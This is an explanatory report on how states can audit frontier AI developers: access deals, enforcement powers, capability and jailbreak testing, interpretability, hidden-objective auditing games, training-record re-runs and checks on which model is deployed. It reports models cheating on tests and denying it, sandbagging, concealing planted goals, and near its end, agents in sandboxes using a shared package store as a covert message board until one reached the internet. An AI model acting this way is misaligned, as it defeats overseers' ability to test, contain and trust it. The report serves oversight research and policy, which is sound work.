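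Auditors can answer some questions only by examining the developer itself. METR, for example, wanted to know whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, headcounts, records of computing power and test scores for unreleased models. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic calls this employee-like access, but Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted use of the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

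This kind of access lets an auditor compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. METR could also read the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the figure could plausibly be above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to a twofold speedup.

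The threshold mattered because Anthropic used it as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Auditors can also find plain mistakes. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other information, including its own tests. A regulator that checked only whether Anthropic had filed a report would have missed both the mistake and the inadequate evidence.

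### Who may read the report

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers could not see most of the reasoning, because Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other AI developers.

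The missing evidence matters because the published figures differ. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and an analysis that included other companies' models gave 1.4. Without the missing evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment in settling on a figure near two.

METR did negotiate some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms are better than some METR has accepted before. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. For a report in May 2026 on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies decided which non-public evidence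 METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

A state can more easily give its officials full access while keeping the details from the public. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, so the Commission could read an unredacted report and publish only its decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the investigation at all, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. Citizens would still have to take someone's word for the result, but it would be the state's word rather than that of the company under examination or an evaluator that needs the company's invitation to return.

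### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about deep access. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to discover, and an auditor can leave with the main idea memorized. Anthropic considers details of computing power and training commercially sensitive. Secrecy may also have some benefit for safety, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research would help every other developer do it.

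This is a stronger argument against publishing secrets than against letting inspectors see them, and its strength also depends on the kind of evidence they need. An auditor investigating whether a model helps with pathogens needs to query the model without its filters, but may not need to know how it was trained. Judging whether the developer's research was accelerating would require much more of that knowledge. A law could therefore tie access to the question under investigation and limit how many people see the most sensitive answers. It could also bar inspectors from joining a competitor for a period after they leave.

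The security objection is that every additional person or computer with access gives thieves another way in. Auditors are attractive targets because they may hold information about several developers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

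An auditor can reduce this risk by knowing less. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Inspectors can also work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR did at Anthropic, so that the files never leave. But the developer then controls the machines used for the audit and could in principle watch what the inspectors look for. To avoid both risks, a government would have to build its own secure facility and protect a collection of secrets more valuable than any one company's.

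Access is also of little use to auditors who lack expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point about METR's arrangement with Anthropic and argued that repeatable tests matter too.

### What follows a bad result

The EU has the most complete set of consequences. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can negotiate first and make the provider's promises binding. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

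The same maximum fine applies to a provider that refuses access or gives misleading answers. If the maximum for obstruction were lower, a developer that expected an audit to go badly would have a reason to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

Most of these powers have no known use so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 providers. One set concerned the safety of the most advanced models and another copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in October that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with security, external evaluation and how the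 companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded companies that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Whether it would actually recall a popular American model depends as much on politics as on law.

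The American order and Accord have no comparable penalties. At the Accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A company could receive a damning audit and release its model anyway. The government might then use another law, as it did with export controls in June 2026. Britain's institute is not a regulator and can't block a release either. It can warn ministers and the developer, but a company it embarrasses in public may not send it the next model.

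Several bills in Congress would add penalties. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies might not know what they must do to pass the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so a developer that ignored an auditor's warning could have to pay the victims.

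Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that a fourth bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If euros and dollars were worth the same, a single continuing violation would take more than six years to cost as much as the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. However, a daily fine gives the company more reason to stop with each day it delays.

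None of the three proposals that Transformer describes had become law by early December 2026, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, its models would by then have made about three years of progress at the old rate.

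## Examining the weights: what tests and inspection can establish

Even with full access to a model's weights and the developer's engineers under orders to help, a state's auditors have to find out what the model can do and when it will do it. They can set it tasks, attack its safeguards, retrain it, or study its internal calculations. All four methods are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out.

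### Why nobody can read the weights

A model's weights contain no written rules for an inspector to read, unlike ordinary software, which is a list of instructions that somebody wrote for a purpose. If a bank's program blocks transfers above £10,000, an inspector can find that rule in the source code and check that it makes no exception for particular customers.

Each weight is a number, such as 0.0173, whose effect depends on the other weights and on the text the model is processing. An inspector who read every weight would therefore still not know whether the model could help to make a biological weapon. Reading all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's weights at one per second would also take almost 89,000 years.

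With a model's weights, auditors can run the model, alter it and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for giving auditors more than black-box access, which was what outside auditors of leading models mostly had at the time.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) was more cautious, treating black-box access as the necessary minimum because such access shows how a system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Later evidence partly supports each side.

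### Capability tests

A capability test gives a model a task and scores the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes several kinds, from question sets a computer can mark to simulated networks for a model to attack. The institute's chemistry and biology sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best models were outscoring the biologists by about 60%.

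A model that knows a lot of biology may still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, so the institute also ran trials with people. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as non-experts who had only the internet, though the estimate was uncertain, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. Such trials come closer to measuring what a regulator needs to know, but they take longer than marking a model's answers.

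Test scores can understate a model's abilities. In late 2024, giving a model the best available supporting software raised its success rate on a programming test by almost 40%. An auditor who gets a poor result may have equipped the model badly, and the institute accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

Scores can also be too high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate the result. Models may also cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a trial by the British institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Auditors therefore have to check how a model got its answer before they credit it with an ability.

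White-box access lets an auditor distinguish missing knowledge from withheld answers, though it does not make the answers any easier to mark. If a model behind filters scores zero on questions about pathogens, a black-box auditor can't tell which is the cause. An auditor with the weights can switch off the filters and then work on removing the refusals.

### Tests of safeguards

To test safeguards, auditors try to make the model help with something it should refuse. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, but the expert effort required to break the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Regulators therefore need to know how much effort it took to break a safeguard, as well as whether auditors broke it.

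The research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from AI models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could get this help from either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead gives the chance that a single attempt will succeed. In November 2026 this was 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons to Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Users can try more than once, which raises their chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once in 50 attempts, and past Neon's in 12. In practice, one person's attempts tend to resemble each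 other, and the company might close the account first.

White-box access makes these tests much stronger. With the weights, software can calculate how a small change to a request would alter the chance of a forbidden answer, and then search for the most effective change instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers developed on an open-weight model and then used successfully on two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they did not have.

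An auditor with the weights can also test the model's refusals without the filters around it. In a black-box test, good filters can hide the fact that the model itself would comply with almost any request. That might be acceptable for the public service, but not if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filters.

### Fine-tuning to find the most a model can do

When a model refuses a harmful request, an auditor may not be able to tell whether it has the ability to comply. Auditors can fine-tune a copy of the model to comply and then repeat the capability tests. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The score after fine-tuning is therefore a better guide than the original score to what someone could do with stolen or published weights. Auditors need either the weights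 or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, so ordinary black-box access is not enough.

If the auditors' training examples contain the dangerous knowledge, a better score may show only that the model learned it from those examples. The auditors can avoid this problem by using examples that teach the model to answer without containing that knowledge.

A poor score after fine-tuning is still weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Developers can spend weeks or months finding the right settings for this kind of training, and an auditor without their code may do it badly. A model may also behave differently when tested, and fine-tuning does not reliably fix this. In the exercise described in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, auditors classified one model in five correctly without fine-tuning and two in five with it.

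### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent. One common tool is a probe, a small program they train to recognise some property of the input from the activations alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users' political views. If no probe could distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the activations, the model would probably not be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Probing is one of the few ways to gather direct evidence that a fault is absent, though a probe might also fail because it is too simple.

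Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to a single idea. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be illusory or have no effect on what the model does.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn activations into ordinary English. Their method uses two further copies of the model:

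1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

The method helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples they could not have found by reading the model's replies. In these examples, the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

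The descriptions also suggested that the model often suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in a standard programming test and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Such signs would give an auditor reason to trust a good result less.

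But the descriptions can be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual objection to such methods, that the describing model may just rewrite the text the original model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find some copying, but they point out that it can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions are shorter than the texts. The method is also slow. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation and becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For now, auditors can use the descriptions as leads to check by other means.

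### Searching for a planted objective

To test whether auditing works, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about and the auditors don't. In 2025 Anthropic made one by training a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. It taught the model that these programs had 52 biases, all of them invented, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It then trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

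Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the weights and a sample of the training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through the programming interface and failed despite extensive efforts.

The experiment can't show whether white-box access alone explains the successful teams' results, because they also had training data that the fourth team lacked. AI agents have since played the same game under different conditions. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent with both interpretability tools and training data, while the 2026 work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues withheld the training data.

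| Auditor | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, 2025 | Weights and sample training data | Yes, all three |
| One human team, 2025 | Queries only | No |
| AI agent, 2025 | Queries, interpretability tools and training data | In 13% of runs; 42% when the researchers combined many runs |
| AI agent, 2026 | Queries and descriptions of activations | In 12% to 15% of runs |
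| AI agent, 2026 | Queries, with or without other interpretability tools | In less than 3% of runs |

The 2025 and 2026 agents used different models and software, so their scores are not directly comparable. But within the 2026 experiment, the descriptions made a large difference without any training data. Earlier agents needed a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the suspect model, and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the earlier tool was partly a complicated way of searching the data for incriminating passages.

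A success rate of 15% also means that an agent with one try will usually miss the objective. Running it many times helps only if someone can pick out the correct report from the wrong ones.

The largest comparison of methods so far is less favourable to white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, and none of the white-box tools did as well.

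In one case the white-box tools clearly did help. Some of the models were biased against AI regulation, and the agent detected this bias in one of them in only 1 of 16 runs when it relied on chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had the right evidence but failed to use it. Some ignored a helpful tool, and others followed false leads from a noisy one. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that auditors with more access will automatically find more. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited models, averaging 51.3% across the tools on the easiest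 group and 22.2% on the hardest.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging, but the tasks were easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. Those three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

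*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compared the internal features of suspect models with those of reference models. One planted objective was to promote an invented brand of dessert, and the feature for it ranked first in all six paired runs. However, the researchers ranked the features by comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, so an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would first have to find the revealing prompts.

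All these experiments are limited because somebody planted the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the kind of narrow training used to do this changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find, and no one would have a known answer to check the auditors' findings against.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

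Suppose auditors send a model 10,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through all 10,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003

If a model passes 10,000 tests in a row, auditors can say with 95% confidence that it fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. A service that received 10 million similar requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditors would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

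The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditors wrote 100 requests and reworded each of them 100 times, they might have closer to 100 independent tests. The upper limit would then be about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

Even testing a perfect random sample of ordinary requests would not protect against people who choose their requests to defeat the safeguard. A peculiar wording might always defeat it but turn up by chance only once in a billion requests. The auditors' 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss that wording, and ordinary users would come across it about once every 100 days. An attacker who found it by searching could use it every time and post it online for others. The average failure rate would have been accurate until then, but the auditors could have learned nothing about this attacker from it.

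The cost of a successful attack is a more useful measure of protection against such people than the average failure rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the testers found no general method of getting past Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. That would deter a bored teenager, but probably not a well-funded criminal group. The estimate also covers only attacks the testers knew about, and someone may invent a cheaper one.

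### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can certify that a dangerous capability is present, because one good demonstration is enough. If a model finds a serious flaw in software and writes a program that exploits it, a second auditor can run the program and see that it works. An auditor can also certify that a safeguard failed by keeping a record of the request and the model's answer. Auditors can make both findings without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

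No auditor can certify that a danger is absent. The model might fail on a request that nobody tried, or gain a dangerous ability from better software or another month of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. In principle, auditors who fully understood a model's internal calculations could rule out whole classes of behaviour. Researchers have done something like this for simple tasks, but Barez and colleagues caution that such work may identify only some of the mechanisms behind a behaviour.

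An auditor can honestly offer only a record of a search. It would name the model version and describe the access, tools and effort, so that readers could distinguish "we found nothing" after an afternoon of queries from the same result after three months with the weights. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers behind the 2025 experiment, told VentureBeat that it would provide "some assurance" if the best auditors failed to find a hidden goal.

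A law that demanded proof of safety before release would therefore block every model, while one that accepted any clean report would encourage developers to hire the least thorough auditor. A regulator can avoid both problems by fixing in advance how thorough audits must be, for instance by requiring fine-tuning tests and a minimum budget for attacks. It would then have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, which is a political judgement that testing cannot settle.

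## Checking the training record and the identity of the deployed model

An auditor who tests a finished model learns little about how the developer made it and nothing about whether the public is using the same model. To find out, the auditor has to check the training record, and someone has to confirm that the running service uses the weights the auditor examined.

### What the record contains

A full training record covers every stage of the pipeline, and each part can answer questions that the finished weights leave open.

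| Part of the record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Data sources and filters | Whether the developer removed what it promised to remove, such as papers on making viruses more infectious |
| Training code | Which behaviour the training rewarded |
| Logs | When an unwanted behaviour first appeared, and whether it was growing |
| Checkpoints (saved intermediate weights) | Which stage of training introduced a fault |
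| Computing use | Whether the chips did more training than the developer declared |
| Fine-tuning stages | Who changed the model after pre-training, and with what examples |

Training logs can show how a fault developed. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that increasingly cheated during the run by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Tests on the finished model might have detected the cheating, but the logs showed that the training had reinforced it, which was the problem the developer would have to fix.

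Auditors can easily use records of computing use to check whether the rest of a training record is complete. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures about a small language model for anyone to try this. The cluster processed about 169,400 tokens a second, so training on 400 billion tokens should have taken 27.3 days, and the paper reports 27.8. If the chips had been busy for 50 days, an auditor would want to know what else had been trained on them.

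All of this evidence comes from the developer, who may have edited it. A company that had trained on forbidden data could submit a false training record that leaves the data out.

### Re-running parts of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests checking a training record by re-running only selected segments of the training and comparing the resulting weights with the record. It rules out repeating the whole run for large models, partly because that would take as much computation as the original. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains why segments are also easier to compare. Two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, but a few steps from a known starting point, on known data, give the same result apart from small numerical differences.

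Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a system of this kind for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. A regulator could follow the same steps:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the data, the settings and the starting model, and gives the auditor a fingerprint of each. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.
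2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every few steps. This has to include everything that affects the next step, such as the state of the random number generator and the model's place in the data, as well as the weights.
3. When training ends, the developer seals the record by handing over a chain of fingerprints, one for each step. Nobody can then rewrite a step without breaking the chain.
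4. Only now does the auditor choose segments at random. A developer who knew the choice in advance could train honestly on those segments and invent the rest.
5. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the preceding checkpoint and the data. The auditor checks them against the fingerprints, re-runs the segment and compares the result with the record.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps, deliberately skipping one update and putting two false entries in the record. The auditing program drew ten steps at random, passed the first seven and rejected the eighth. The record gave the size of that step's update as zero, while the re-run gave about 0.085. The program then stopped, and found the other two faults only when the researchers directed it to them. To check the eight steps, it had to re-run 34, because each check started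 from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took about 145 seconds, 40% as long as the training.

Storage is a problem for larger models. A common training method keeps two running averages for every weight, and a checkpoint has to include them. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 34 terabytes, and 300 checkpoints would need about 10,000 terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by drawing the segments to be checked during training, so that the developer can delete the others. But if the number of checks is fixed, a developer who has seen the last one knows that it can fake the rest of the run.

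### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100 because each sum rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Training involves an enormous number of sums, which different chips divide up in different ways, so their results can vary. Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes. For example, Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

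One solution is to accept any result that is close enough. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures the error as a fraction of the distance that the weights moved during the segment. The limit is hard to set, though. Nguyen and colleagues based theirs on the differences they found when they re-ran their own honest training. For one type of image-recognition model, the limit ranged from 5% to 84%. In one case it was 65%, and a segment passed although the last 15 of its 50 steps were fake.

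Xia and colleagues instead eliminated the differences by making the chips calculate in a fixed way. They then re-ran 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. Recording the training this way made it 13% to 50% slower for a 7-billion-weight model, and the auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

Donaghy and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that they give identical results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Anyone can now check a step of their model, Open-1B, on a home computer. But the training cost about five times as much as with standard software, and they used only a tenth as much data as the developers of a comparable model. If a leading model cost $300 million to train, this method would add $1.2 billion. A government would probably do better to accept the smaller slowdown and buy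 matching chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, which could also protect the developer's secrets.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Nguyen and colleagues' models had at most about 500,000 weights.

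### How many segments to check

Suppose that a developer has altered a fraction *f* of the segments. A single random check misses the alteration with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 300 checks, an auditor has about a 95% chance of finding an alteration that affects 1% of the segments, but only a 3% chance of finding one that affects 1 in 10,000. If a record has 10,000 segments and only one was altered, the auditor would have to re-run 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

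Random checks therefore work much better against a developer that fakes training to save money than against a saboteur. The developer has to fake a lot of training to save much, but a saboteur can do harm with a small change. Donaghy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a few poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a large model.

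The formula assumes that the developer can't predict the checks and that an altered segment always fails when checked. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with experiments in which they faked 10% of the training and made ten checks. The formula gives a 35% chance of escaping detection, and between 31% and 49% of the runs escaped, depending on the type of model. Most of the excess over 35% seems to have been due to chance in which segments were selected for checking.

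Auditors can sometimes improve their chances of finding altered steps by concentrating on suspicious ones, such as those where the model's error rate jumped. Xia and colleagues tested this by quadrupling the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, at five or ten points in a run. Concentrating on suspicious steps cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When the researchers skipped updates instead, the altered steps did not stand out, and the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. They also set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not know.

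Even a complete re-run of the training would not expose a poisoned document in the declared data, because the result would still match the record. The developer might not know about the document either, if it came from the web. Someone still has to search the data for such documents, though the record does establish which data to search.

The training record also has to lead to the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues admit that someone could pass their checks with the record of one training run and then submit a model from another. To prevent this, an auditor can check that each segment starts with the weights that the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. The auditor only needs to compare fingerprints of the weights.

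### Proving that the public is using the same model

After an audit, a developer could still serve a different model, such as a smaller one that saves money or one that pleases customers by refusing fewer requests. An auditor can check for a substitution in five ways. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods for governing models in use, including hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs.

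| Method | What it checks | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | The stored weights | Minutes of computing | Routine |
| Attestation by secure hardware | The model and software that a server has loaded | Some slowdown, plus the work of moving the service to suitable servers | Hardware on sale; two to three years from use in AI services, according to Ansari |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | Whether two models tend to give the same answers | Thousands of queries | Usable now, but easy to evade |
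| Re-computation of sampled outputs | Whether particular answers came from the examined weights | Roughly in proportion to the sample | Research stage |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether an answer came from the examined weights | Far too high for leading models | Five to ten years away, according to Ansari |

**File fingerprints** are the simplest way to check which model is deployed. The auditor calculates a fingerprint of the examined weights and compares it with the fingerprint of the file on the developer's server. At two gigabytes a second, calculating a fingerprint would take 13 minutes for Kimi K3. But a server can store the approved file and run a different one. Developers also serve compressed copies of their models, which have different fingerprints even when they behave almost identically to the original, so the auditor would have to approve each copy.

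**Attestation** lets an auditor check which model a developer is running, since the developer could store one model and run another. A secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights it loads, then signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor can check the signature remotely. Nvidia sells AI chips with security features of this kind, and Google rents out secure servers. However, Ansari examined the main AI services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found that none let customers verify a model this way. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, since the technology exists. A law could change those decisions, but the auditor would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer might be able to extract the key because it has physical access to the chips.

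**Statistical comparison** needs no help from the developer once the auditor has a copy of the approved model. The auditor puts the same questions to that copy and to the public service many times and compares the answers. The auditor can't expect the answers to match exactly, because the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens vary from run to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several kinds of Nvidia and Huawei chips. Small differences between models take many queries to detect. If the approved model answered "yes" to a question half the time and the public one did so 55% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,600 answers from each to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

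A dishonest developer could also recognise an auditor's account and send the auditor's questions to the approved model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts, but they would still miss a backdoor whose trigger they never typed.

**Re-computation** checks the model's answers by re-running them, as is done with training segments. The developer keeps a sealed log of questions and answers, and the auditor runs a sample of the questions through the approved weights. The same sampling formula applies, and so does the same numerical problem, although Xia and colleagues note that *Hawkeye* can reproduce an Nvidia chip's main calculations exactly on an ordinary processor. Another objection is that auditors would be reading what people typed, which might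 include medical questions or company secrets.

**Cryptographic proofs** would avoid this intrusion. The developer would attach to each answer a proof that it came from the approved weights, without revealing the weights or the question. Researchers have done this for small models. For leading models, Ansari estimates that the extra computing and delay would be orders of magnitude more than a commercial service could tolerate.

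A regulator starting now would probably have to combine fingerprints with undercover queries, and require attestation as companies moved to suitable servers. This could catch a company that swapped its model for a cheaper one. It would be much less reliable against a government running the model itself. Ansari found no method adequate against a highly capable state in that position.

### How an audit goes out of date

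An audit applies to one version of a model. Any further training produces new weights with a new fingerprint, but the fingerprint does not show how much the change matters. Regulators therefore need a rule about which changes require new tests.

A model can also become more capable while its weights stay the same. Ansari describes two ways this happens. Developers can let the model use more computing power on each question, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. They can also turn it into an agent by giving it tools, a memory and access to other systems. Suppose an auditor tests a model that can only chat, and the developer later connects it to a web browser and a program that runs code. The fingerprint would still match, but the auditor would never have tested the system the public was using. An audit certificate should therefore specify the tools and the amount of reasoning as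 well as the weights.

An audit at release also misses any harm a model does while the developer is still using it internally, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Hugging Face incident

The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training it and several others in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep most agents from communicating with one another or reaching the internet. But the sandboxes had access to a shared store of software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the store as a message board, and two weeks after the first note, one found a way to reach the internet through it.

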